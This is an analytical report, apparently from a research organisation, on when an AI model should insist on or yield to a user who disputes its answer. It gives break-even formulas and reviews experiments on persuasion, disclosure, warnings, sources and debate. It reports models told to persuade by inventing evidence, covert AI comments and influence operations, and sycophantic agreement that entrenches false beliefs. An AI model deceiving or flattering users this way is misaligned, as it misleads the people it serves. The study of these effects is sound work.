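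Covert influence operations also had trouble finding an audience. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report covered five operations, and according to Tadepalli, none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads. Many of them used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

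These failures show how hard it is to attract readers with fake accounts, even when the text costs almost nothing, but they don't show how the text affects people who read and answer it. The reports also include only operations that OpenAI found, and one that blended in would be harder to find. The first report, from 2024, predates the models that beat the debaters.

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, gives more weight to this lack of visible influence than to the experiments. Using a broad definition of persuasion, Linch places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional. This is compatible with the experimental results, because a model can be better than a professional canvasser at persuading people who are already listening but worse at getting them to listen.

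In one of Linch's examples, a model did better outside the laboratory. In an OpenAI test, raters placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of a human baseline. AI comments ranked higher than that in the covert experiment on r/changemyview. The two rankings use different measures, so the gap may mean little. But that forum's users want to hear counterarguments, so a persuader there gets the attention that campaign chatbots and fake accounts lacked.

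### When the user starts the conversation

Voters already ask chatbots about candidates, and Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that campaigns are learning to influence the answers. This approach avoids the problem of ignored text messages, because the voter starts the conversation. Jordan Haines, the chief technology officer of the liberal-leaning organisation Run for Something, says that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines leads a team that built a system for campaigns, so the claim calls for some caution.

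When a user disputes an answer, the topic has already come up, the user has read the answer closely enough to disagree with it, and the next reply will address the disagreement. In the two-step formula, the share who receive the arguments is therefore close to 1. The stealth figure of 0.034 does not apply to disputes, because it averages over people who may never have mentioned the subject.

The other half of the formula, the effect on people who receive the arguments, could still be smaller than in an experiment, because users asked for an answer and never agreed to a debate. But this may also make them less guarded, since knowing a persuader's aims has either reduced the effect or made no clear difference.

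Users can also leave before reading the assistant's defence, but those who read even one reply may already have received most of its effect. In *Just the Facts*, a single message that answered the person's reasons worked nearly as well as a full conversation.

Looking things up is a much better protection. Most experiments measured beliefs within minutes, before people had much chance or reason to check what they had heard. Outside an experiment, a voter who doubts a registration deadline can quickly find it on the election office's website. How much this helps depends on how easy the question is to settle and whether people check at all. Some will have asked the assistant because they didn't want to search, and a detailed defence of the answer may convince them that they don't need to.

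People who object also differ from people assigned to hear an argument. Some, like Husk and Karpathy, object because they know the answer, and more supporting claims won't change their minds. Tomaino found that people are generally reluctant to argue with an AI, so those who do it anyway may have better reasons than most. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between models and human persuaders, the models led by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more. Knowledge seems to reduce the models' advantage somewhat, but a user with only a vague suspicion doesn't know much about the issue.

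The Boston Consulting Group study comes closest to observing such disputes in practice, but Walsh's account of it doesn't report how much the consultants' beliefs changed. The size of the effect in real disputes is therefore unknown.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure it by combining methods they have already used separately. Kalla gave people a chatbot for everyday use and changed its behaviour for a randomly chosen group. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), tested ChatGPT in people's real accounts. In the last days before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions twice with the chatbot's memory on and twice with it off, and two other AI models rated the answers for political slant. The audit shows that volunteers will let researchers study their own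 assistants, though it did not measure whether the answers changed what users believed.

An experiment on disputes could work like this:

1. Volunteers agree to use a research version of an assistant for several weeks, knowing that it may sometimes respond in experimental ways.
2. Whenever a user disputes an answer that can be checked, a computer decides at random whether the assistant defends the answer with reasons or withdraws it.
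3. The next day, a short survey asks what the user now believes and whether they looked it up.
4. Fact-checkers who don't know how the assistant responded establish whether its original answer was right.

Comparing the two groups, separately for right and wrong answers, would show how much a model's insistence changes what people believe. The comparison would include the effects of users leaving early or checking the answer elsewhere, which laboratory experiments mostly exclude. The study could also record how often users dispute answers.

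The same rule of thumb that applied to personalisation gives the necessary size. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the standard deviation is 0.5, so detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes

16 × (0.5 / 0.1)² = 400

disputes in each group. That means 800 disputes in which the assistant was wrong and another 800 in which it was right. With as many people as Kalla recruited, about one suitable dispute for every two participants would be enough, provided that right and wrong answers were equally common among them. If users mostly disputed right answers, or mostly wrong ones, collecting enough of the rarer kind would take longer.

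The harder problem is ethical, because the model would defend a false answer to some volunteers and withdraw a true one with others. Researchers would have to exclude questions about medicine, money and voting, and correct every error afterwards. That would leave disputes about films, sports results and geography, where a wrong belief does little harm and people have less reason to look anything up.

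## How does persuasive power change the expected damage of insisting?

A more persuasive model does more damage when it insists on a wrong answer, but also more good when it insists on a right one. Its persuasiveness alone therefore doesn't tell us whether it should insist, but we can work that out with a short calculation if we have a few other numbers. None of the studies described so far does this calculation, but several measured something close to the numbers required.

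### The value of insisting in one dispute

Suppose a user disputes an answer, and the model can either insist or yield. The better choice depends on five quantities:

- p is the chance that the model is right, given that the user disagrees with it.
- c is the correction rate. When the model is right, it is how much insisting, compared with yielding, raises the chance that the user ends up right. If 40% of users end up right after the model insists and 10% after it yields, c is 0.3.
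- m is the misleading rate. When the model is wrong, it is how much insisting, compared with yielding, raises the chance that the user ends up wrong.
- G is the gain from each user whom the model corrects.
- L is the loss from each user whom the model misleads.

Insisting does good when the model is right and the user comes round, which is worth p × c × G on average. It does harm when the model is wrong and the user comes round, which costs (1 − p) × m × L. That cost is the expected damage. Compared with yielding,

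value of insisting = p × c × G − (1 − p) × m × L

The value is zero at the break-even probability, and insisting pays if p is higher than that:

break-even probability = mL / (mL + cG)

Now suppose that arguments for true and false answers work equally well, so that c and m both equal some number k. The value of insisting becomes

k × (pG − (1 − p)L)

and k cancels out of the break-even probability, leaving L / (L + G). A model that becomes three times as persuasive does three times as much damage and three times as much good. If insisting was worthwhile before, it is now three times as worthwhile, and if it was harmful, it is now three times as harmful. Persuasive power raises the stakes of the choice between insisting and yielding, but it doesn't change which is better.

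### A worked example

Suppose a model and a user answer questions that have two possible answers. The model is right 90% of the time, the user is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, only the model is right on 270 and only the user is right on 70. They disagree on these 340 questions, so the probability p that the model is right when they disagree is 270/340, or about 0.79.

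If the user is right 95% of the time, the model is right in 45 of the disagreements and the user in 95, so p is only 0.32. The model is as accurate as before, but it is now probably wrong when the two disagree. Husk could count the e's in "seventeen", so p in that dispute was close to zero, however good the voice mode's answers usually were.

The table shows the outcomes of 1,000 disputes with the first user, who is right 70% of the time. The last column assumes that misleading someone does five times as much harm as correcting someone does good.

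| Rates | Users corrected | Users misled | Net result if L = G | Net result if L = 5G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = m = 0.1 | 79 | 21 | +59G | −24G |
| c = m = 0.3 | 238 | 62 | +176G | −71G |
| c = 0.3, m = 0.15 | 238 | 31 | +207G | +84G |

Suppose persuading someone of a wrong answer does five times as much harm as persuading them of a right one does good (L = 5G). If right and wrong arguments persuade equally often, the model must be right in more than 5/6 of disputes, or 83%, for insisting to do more good than harm on average. The model is right in 79%, so insisting does net harm, and tripling its persuasiveness triples that harm. If wrong arguments persuade only half as often as right ones, the threshold falls to 71%, and insisting does net good.

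The example leaves out some features of real disputes. The 70% should be the user's accuracy on the questions they actually dispute, which may be higher than their general accuracy because many people don't bother to argue with an AI. A higher figure would lower p. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, since some questions are hard for everyone. If the model and the user are both wrong on 60 of the 1,000 questions instead of 30, p rises to 240/280, or 0.86, and insisting does more good than harm on average even with L = 5G and equal rates. But p rises only because the two now agree on more wrong answers, and those questions are never disputed. And when a question has many possible answers, both sides can be wrong, so a mistaken model sometimes only replaces one wrong belief with another.

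A model can also raise p by reconsidering before it decides whether to insist. On medical exam questions that GPT-5.2 had first declined to answer, it adopted correct suggestions about 90% of the time and incorrect ones about 20%, according to *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026). If a model changed its own answers at those rates, it would keep 635 of 794 right answers and 21 of 206 wrong ones. Of the answers it still defended, 97% would be right, well above 0.83. Some other models adopted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, about 45% to 50%. Their p would stay near 0.79, because they would be about as likely to keep a wrong answer as a right one.

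### Measured correction and misleading rates

Most persuasive effects can't go straight into the formula because they are average shifts on a scale, while c and m concern how many people end up with a different answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured both. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a version of GPT that the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to invent evidence.

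In the last conversation of the first experiment, confidence shifted by 33 points on average, and 79% of people adopted the model's answer. In the third experiment, the average shift was larger, at 39 points, but only 42% adopted the model's answer because people started out more confident in their own. They began about 95% confident, compared with about 21% in the first experiment, so even a large shift could leave them with their original answer.

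The contest between models and human persuaders shows a similar mismatch. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models beat the various groups of human persuaders by 4.1 to 8.2 points on the opinion scale. The models' lead was 16.5 percentage points in the share of opponents who ended up supporting the policy (48%, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups).

Experiments that count right and wrong answers are more useful. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, c is roughly the share of people's errors that right arguments corrected, and m is roughly the share of their correct answers that wrong arguments spoiled. The same method works for Shaw and Nave's experiment in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, in which people could choose to consult a chatbot. Their accuracy was about 46% without help, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust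 in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

The last two columns of the table assume L = 5G, and the net results are for 1,000 disputes with the user who is right 70% of the time. The figures were rounded only after the calculation.

| Persuader | c | m | Break-even probability | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans (Liu and colleagues) | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.68 | +93G |
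| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Liu and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.72 | +104G |
| DeepSeek v3 (Liu and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.78 | +28G |
| Optional chatbot (Shaw and Nave) | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.78 | +32G |
| Other participants (Jones and colleagues) | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.72 | +176G |
| GPT-5 (Jones and colleagues) | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.80 | −29G |

None of these rows gives exactly the quantity in the formula. The first four compare an adviser with no adviser, rather than with one that yields. The last two give the share of people who adopted the persuader's answer, without subtracting those who would have changed their minds anyway. Comparing persuaders within a study is therefore safer than comparing them across studies.

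Both studies that included humans suggest that a stronger persuader has to be right more often. Claude's expected damage was nearly twice that of paid humans (221G compared with 114G), but its net result was only about a tenth better. GPT-5 corrected more people than the human persuaders in its experiment but misled almost twice as many, so its net result was a loss rather than the humans' gain. The GPT-5 comparison is uncertain because the difference between its truth advantage and the humans' could be due to chance.

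The closest thing to a comparison between insisting and yielding comes from Jones and colleagues' experiments, in which the model sometimes gave up its assigned answer. Across all four experiments, people who had disagreed with the model adopted its answer 71% of the time if it stood firm and 8% of the time if it conceded. This 63-percentage-point gap probably overstates the effect of insisting. The model conceded almost only when it was arguing for a false answer, and more often to people who disagreed with it, so many of those people may have been hard to convince anyway.

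In pooled results from conversations where the model's record couldn't distort the comparison, people adopted true answers 81% of the time and false ones 71%. If we accept the 8% as a rough baseline, subtracting it gives a c of about 0.73 and an m of about 0.63. With L = 5G, the break-even probability is 0.81, and 1,000 disputes with the first user produce a loss of about 69G.

These rates would probably be lower if the model were honestly mistaken. The researchers told the model to persuade, the participants earned nothing for correct answers, and the questions confuse most people. Two other experiments, in which people saw an AI's judgement and an explanation, found more switching than the quiz but less than in this experiment. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants switched 42.9% of the time when the AI disagreed with their first choice. In *The explanation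 makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles and then saw GPT's classification, which was sometimes wrong. When they had disagreed with GPT and read a detailed explanation, they switched to its label in 32 of 76 cases (42%). Both figures mix cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they indicate roughly how large c and m are, but not how much they differ.

### Why stronger persuaders may have to be right more often

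The break-even probability stays the same only if c and m grow in proportion, which they can't do indefinitely because neither can exceed 1. A persuader who convinces everyone of everything has c = m = 1, and so has no truth advantage.

Suppose a false argument has odds of 1 to 4 of convincing someone, and a true argument has twice those odds. Then 20% of people accept the false argument and 33% accept the true one. If greater skill multiplies both odds by ten, the shares rise to 71% and 83%. True arguments still have twice the odds, but the misleading rate has risen from 60% of the correction rate to 86% of it. With L = 5G, the break-even probability rises from 0.75 to 0.81. Greater persuasive power can therefore shrink the advantage of true arguments even if arguments for false answers get no better relative to those for true ones.

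Users' own knowledge reduces the expected damage, because people who know the right answer are harder to mislead. Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were right adopted the model's false answer 82% of the time if they were 50% confident and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. Confidence made less difference to people who were wrong, who adopted the true answer 83% of the time at 50% confidence and 77% at 90%. The more confident group therefore shows a truth advantage of 17 percentage points, but with L = 5G this lowers the break-even probability only from 0.83 to 0.80.

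Users' confidence isn't a reliable safeguard either. In these experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but they weren't any harder to persuade. This makes insisting riskier when an expert objects, because the expert is more likely to be right, which lowers p, but their expertise doesn't seem to lower m.

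People lose almost all of that check if they stop consulting their own knowledge. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found the effect in its title even when the advice was wrong and people earned money for accuracy. This suggests that advice may also reduce doubt, and someone who no longer feels unsure has less reason to look for another source.

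A change in the model's accuracy changes p but not the break-even probability. In the *Levers* study, several changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. If the same happened to a model's answers and its accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, p would fall from 0.79 to 0.71 against the user who is right 70% of the time. In the most favourable row of the worked example, where wrong arguments are half as effective as right ones, a gain of 84G would become a loss of 6G.

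A model that is usually right can also become more persuasive when it is wrong. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants learned after each conversation whether the model had been right. The model then argued against the correct answer they were most sure of. It talked 67% of them out of that answer if it had been right four times in a row, and 21% if it had been wrong all four times. If a good record raised the misleading rate by that much in ordinary use, errors would have to become less than a third as common for the total damage to fall. Participants who received no feedback followed the reliable model 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

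### When a wrong belief costs more than a right one gains

A user who ends up wrong usually suffers the same harm whether the model misled them or failed to correct them. For a trivia question, L and G are about equal, so if true and false arguments work equally well, the model only has to be right in more than half of its disputes for insisting to reduce expected damage.

The two possible mistakes can have very different consequences. Suppose the model and the user disagree about whether two medicines are safe to take together. If the model says yes and the user says no, persuading the user saves a little inconvenience when the model is right but may put them in hospital when it is wrong, so L is much larger than G. If the model says no and the user says yes, G is much larger than L. With L at a fifth of G and equal rates, the break-even probability is only 0.17. The model should then keep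 warning even the user who is right 95% of the time, although the model is wrong in 68% of those disputes.

So the ratio of L to G depends on the particular question and answer, not on the model. Telling a model to yield on every question in a "high stakes" subject such as medicine would suppress useful warnings along with dangerous reassurance.

L is also larger when a choice can't be reversed, as with a missed registration deadline. Because millions of people use the same model, it may repeat the same error to many of them, which can do more harm than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

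The ratio of L to G affects the break-even probability more than most of the measured differences in persuasion do. When the misleading and correction rates are equal, raising L from G to 5G moves the break-even probability from 0.50 to 0.83, and raising it to 20G moves it to 0.95. If L is 5G and the misleading rate is half the correction rate, the break-even probability falls only from 0.83 to 0.71.

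### Yielding also persuades

Yielding sounds like the cautious choice, but it can strengthen a user's false belief.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that agreement can mislead even a perfectly logical person. Suppose someone has seen a little evidence and formed a guess about a rule. They tell a chatbot their guess, and the chatbot responds with examples chosen to fit it. The person takes these for ordinary examples from the world and updates accordingly. If people choose their guesses in proportion to how likely they think each rule is, then on average

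belief in a rule after the example = belief in the rule before it

As a group, they get no closer to the truth, but each person keeps seeing examples that fit their own guess and so becomes more certain of it.

For example, suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and is torn between "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers". If 10 sequences in the game fit the narrow rule and 100 fit the broad one, each randomly chosen example that goes up by two is ten times as likely under the narrow rule. After two such examples, the odds for the narrow rule are 100 to 1. But if the chatbot picked the examples to match the person's guess, they give no evidence for either rule, although both are valid under the broad one.

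Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1, using a game in which the true rule was "all three numbers must be even". When the chatbot had instructions to confirm people's guesses, their confidence rose by 9.5 points over three rounds, and 8.4% found the rule. The effect was similar when the chatbot had no special instructions about which examples to choose. Confidence rose by 5.4 points, and 5.9% found the rule. When people saw random sequences of even numbers, their confidence fell by 56.8 points, and 29.5% found the rule. More people in the random group failed to finish, which may have affected the comparison, but the gap is large.

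This wasn't a dispute, and nobody yielded, so *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. In that study, 200 people discussed policy topics with versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one of which was told to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with this version and 3.6% with the default one. Their opinions became stronger in 19.0% of discussions with this version and 28.3% with the default. Overall, people changed their opinions about equally often with both. The topics had no right answers, so the results can't be used to estimate c or m separately, but they suggest that an agreeable assistant leaves people surer of what they already thought.

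Agreement doesn't always have that effect. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, people's confidence fell by 8 points when the model argued for the answer they had already given. Their confidence had started at about 87%, so it had little room to rise.

The formula already allows for yielding as a form of persuasion, because c and m compare insisting with yielding and not with silence. If yielding makes a mistaken user less likely to discover the truth, c goes up. But yielding also reassures users who are right, which raises m. Suppose it raises both rates by the same amount y. The value of insisting then changes by

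y × (pG − (1 − p)L)

For the user who is right 70% of the time, this favours insisting if L = G and yielding if L = 5G. Confirmation is therefore not a reason to insist in general. It would be if praise and agreement entrenched mistaken users more than they protected correct ones, but nobody has measured this.

### Compared with what?

Another objection is that the choice between insisting and yielding is too narrow. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), Ben Tappin argues that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what people would have done without it. Tappin, who co-wrote the *Levers* study and the study of the contest with human persuaders, compares this to drug trials, where a drug that looks useful next to a placebo can look useless next to the existing treatment.

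The evidence that Tappin reviews fits this argument. In one study, people who explored US crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who did no research, but no more accurate than those of people who searched the internet. A later study in the UK found the same pattern with newer chatbots and more topics. Chatbots sometimes did as well as or better than material written by scientific organisations, and sometimes worse. Most of this research used versions of ChatGPT that are now old.

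Tappin's comparison is the right one for deciding whether people should use an assistant at all. In the worked example, a user working alone gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. With c = m = 0.3, a model that always insists corrects 81 wrong answers and changes 21 right answers to wrong ones, which brings the total to 760. This is better than no help, but a user who would have reached 760 with a search engine gains nothing.

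In a dispute, the user's other sources of information affect both c and m. Suppose insisting changes the minds of 30% of users, so c and m are both 0.30. If 20% of users would look up the answer and find the right one whatever the model says, insisting affects only the other 80%. Both rates then fall to 0.24, and the break-even probability stays at 0.83 for L = 5G.

The result is different if a detailed defence convinces people that they don't need to look things up, so they do so only when the model yields. When the model is right, insisting still corrects 30% of mistaken users, but 20% would have corrected themselves if the model had yielded, so c is only 0.1. When the model is wrong, m is still 0.3, since users who were right would have stayed right. The break-even probability rises to 0.94 because the persuasive answer keeps users from consulting a better source.

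## What reduces the harm of wrong arguments without weakening right ones?

A useful remedy has to lower persuasion towards false conclusions more than persuasion towards true ones. In the break-even calculation, it has to cut the misleading rate m by a larger share than the correction rate c. A warning that made people ignore chatbots altogether wouldn't do this, because it would remove all the benefit of right arguments along with all the harm of wrong ones.

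A remedy that halves the persuasion rates of both right and wrong arguments also halves the gain or loss from insisting, but it doesn't change the break-even probability. An equal cut therefore helps only in disputes where the model would have done better to yield.

### Disclosing a chatbot's purpose

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking with an AI. The week before, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested whether this knowledge makes people harder to persuade. In their experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked with GPT-5.6 Terra for two to six turns. The chatbot argued for one of 60 policies, which the researchers picked because they had produced large shifts in the *Levers* study. Its instructions were to use facts and evidence and to keep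 its goal secret.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the chatbot as an AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

These are changes from before to after the conversation, but the researchers assigned the labels at random, so the differences between groups show the labels' effects. The AI label had practically no effect, and the experiment ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points. Disclosing the goal lowered persuasion by a further 6.8 points (4.4 to 9.3).

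The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, at least 98% of participants knew that they had talked with a chatbot, and 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The longer disclosure named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its purpose. People who read it argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure mattered.

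The policies had no right answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether disclosure weakens wrong arguments more than right ones. *Just the Facts* provides a weak hint that it might. When its model argued against conspiracy theories, telling people beforehand that it would try to change their minds made no clear difference to how persuasive it was. But those results don't rule out a reduction of about half, and the two studies used different topics and wording.

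Disclosing an instruction to persuade could protect people from a campaign's chatbot, but it can't do much about unintended errors by an assistant that was given no such instruction.

### A four-sentence warning

A general warning avoids this problem because it applies to every chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested one that takes a few seconds to read. It tells people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they sometimes make honest mistakes, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or present only one side.

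In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The models were told to argue against each person's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person started near the middle. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (37% to 59%). In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the model would take made no detectable difference.

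The 48% figure depends on how the results are combined. The warning reduced the shift by 2.1 points, and the average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. The two calculations weight topics differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3). The warning clearly works, but it may remove less than half of the effect on a typical topic.

Orchinik and Rand also found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, and conclude that the warning protected people specifically against political persuasion. But someone can trust AI as much as before and still discount a correct argument that comes straight after a warning, so this result doesn't show that the warning spares correct arguments. Like the disclosure experiment, this one did not test true and false conclusions separately, and the researchers leave factual beliefs to future work.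 Limiting the length and speed of a model's replies also makes it less persuasive about policies, but the effects on true and false conclusions have not been tested separately there either.

Seeing a model make mistakes may help people more than reading that it can. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants learned after each of four conversations whether the model had been right. If it had always been right, they adopted its next answer about 94% of the time when that answer was true and 96% when it was false. If it had been wrong half the time, they adopted true answers about 87% of the time and false ones about 71%. Adoption was therefore 25 percentage points lower for false answers and only 7 points lower for true ones. Each percentage comes from 16 to 24 people, though, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

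### Wording that expresses doubt

A warning applies to all of a model's answers, but a model can express doubt about only the ones most likely to be wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people read a plain statement as a confident one, and proposes that models convey uncertainty in words or as a score.

Whether this is selective depends on which answers the model hedges. Let w be the share of wrong answers that it hedges, r the share of right answers that it hedges, and s the share of persuasion that a hedge removes. Then

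new misleading rate = m × (1 − s × w)

new correction rate = c × (1 − s × r)

If the model hedges its wrong and right answers equally often (w = r), hedging has the same effect as a general warning. But suppose a hedge halves persuasion, and the model hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If m and c both start at 0.3, m falls to 0.21 and c only to 0.27. For the user who is right 70% of the time, with L = 5G, the loss from insisting shrinks from 71G per 1,000 disputes to about 2G. A gap between w and r is realistic, because current models' confidence carries some information about whether they are right. The model would still state its high-confidence errors without a hedge.

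People also have to respond to doubt as intended. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that matching a model's confidence to its accuracy isn't enough, because what matters is how people act on its answers. It cites research in which a medium level of stated uncertainty increased trust, perhaps because a modest adviser seems honest. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments and reports that some ways of expressing uncertainty helped people rely on the right answers, while others didn't.

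Readers can also easily mistake a model's politeness for doubt. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, when people who wanted information had stated something false, 29% of models' replies mixed objections with affirmation, usually with the affirmation first. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined replies to simulated users who challenged an answer. Models from Chinese developers kept their claim in 76% of cases and validated the user in 82%. If both figures cover all the replies, at least 58% did both. A reader could easily take such a reply for a concession. A stated probability avoids this, because a model can be friendly and still write that it is 95% sure a date the user gave is wrong.

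### Sources that people can check

Kim and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that measured a remedy's effect on right and wrong answers separately. They gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each person saw answers from a fictional assistant, some right and some wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with three clickable sources.

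| What came with the answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. The relevant comparison is therefore how much adding sources or explanations changed agreement. Adding sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, so sources reduced the harm of wrong answers without weakening right ones. Adding explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

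Assistants usually explain their answers, so the last row is the most realistic. Adding sources to an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by about 6 points and hardly changed agreement with right ones. Adding an explanation to sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong ones by 8.7. By the break-even formula, the explanation is worth adding if the answer is at least 57% likely to be right when L = G, or 87% when L = 5G.

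Only about 28% of people clicked on a source when there was no explanation. If these people account for the whole 10-point fall, more than a third of them must have rejected a wrong answer they would otherwise have accepted. The sources were also unusually good. The researchers found them real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted Theta's wrong answers. An assistant that cites poor sources, or pages that repeat its error, would offer less protection. Some participants also found answers more credible simply because they included links.

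Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, compared with none of the 12 for right answers, and people relied less on the ones that did. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight such contradictions. This would affect wrong answers more than right ones as long as contradictions remain more common in wrong answers.

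### Hearing the other side

Another remedy is to have a second model argue against the first. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the models could read, choosing between a right answer and a plausible wrong one. In debates, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo each defended one answer for three rounds. For comparison, other judges heard a single model argue for one answer, which was wrong half the time, without knowing when it was wrong.

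Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% after hearing a single advocate and 88% after a debate. They therefore made about half as many errors after a debate as after hearing a single advocate.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them write several arguments and selecting the most convincing. This made language-model judges less accurate when they heard a single advocate but more accurate when they heard a debate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. If this also holds for human judges, more persuasive models could make them more accurate, as long as each model faces an opponent.

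In the experiment, software checked the debaters' quotations against the story and marked the genuine ones, a safeguard that ordinary conversations lack. Without quotations, model judges were less accurate, because a debater defending the wrong answer could more easily make up its own version of the story.

Later results are mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared the two methods on COVID-19 claims, using judges with differing beliefs, and found that debate helped them assess the claims. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, removed the hidden text and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single advocate barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

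There were only two options, so judges who forgot their first answer and guessed would also have improved, from 41% to 50%. The debate group's 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, because the percentages imply a group of 92 judges, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. The group's 9-point lead over the single-advocate group could also be due to chance.

Language models were less reliable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Giving people more models to talk with didn't clearly help. When human judges discussed a debate with two models, each assigned to defend one side, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that Carro and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

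Debate could still help with honest errors, because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which side is wrong. A user who disputes an answer has already supplied the opposing one, so the assistant could present the best case for each. This would help least when the evidence for the right answer is missing from both the model's training and the sources it can search. Nobody has tested this approach in disputes between users and assistants.

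### Why telling a model to be accurate isn't enough

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims weakened its case for conspiracy theories, but such an instruction can't remove errors that the model classifies as true. Stronger wording doesn't change that classification, and may lead the model to defend the wrong answer more firmly, because giving up an answer it classifies as true would seem to break the instruction.

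The instruction could help with errors the model assigns a low probability, if it leads the model to express doubt or decline to answer. For other errors, the model needs information it doesn't have, such as an up-to-date page from an election office.

### Stating a disagreement once

When a user disputes an answer, an assistant could say once that it disagrees, explain why, state how confident it is, and leave the decision to the user. If the user repeated the objection without new evidence, the assistant would neither argue further nor pretend to agree.

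To see what this would have to achieve, let a be the share of the correction rate that remains when the model states its disagreement once instead of insisting, and b the share of the misleading rate that remains. Compared with yielding,

value of stating once = p × a × c × G − (1 − p) × b × m × L

If a and b are equal, the value of stating a disagreement once is a times the value of insisting. This is always between the values of insisting and yielding, so one of those two is better. Stating a disagreement once can beat both only if it is selective, meaning that b is smaller than a.

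The table shows how selective it has to be in 1,000 disputes with the user who is right 70% of the time. Insisting again has c = m = 0.3, and all figures are relative to yielding.

| Response | Users corrected | Users misled | Net result if L = G | Net result if L = 5G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insist | 238 | 62 | +176G | −71G |
| State once, a = b = 0.8 | 191 | 49 | +141G | −56G |
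| State once, a = 0.9, b = 0.6 | 214 | 37 | +177G | +29G |

In the last row, stating the disagreement once keeps 90% of the corrections and 60% of the harm. This beats both alternatives, narrowly when L = G and clearly when L = 5G.
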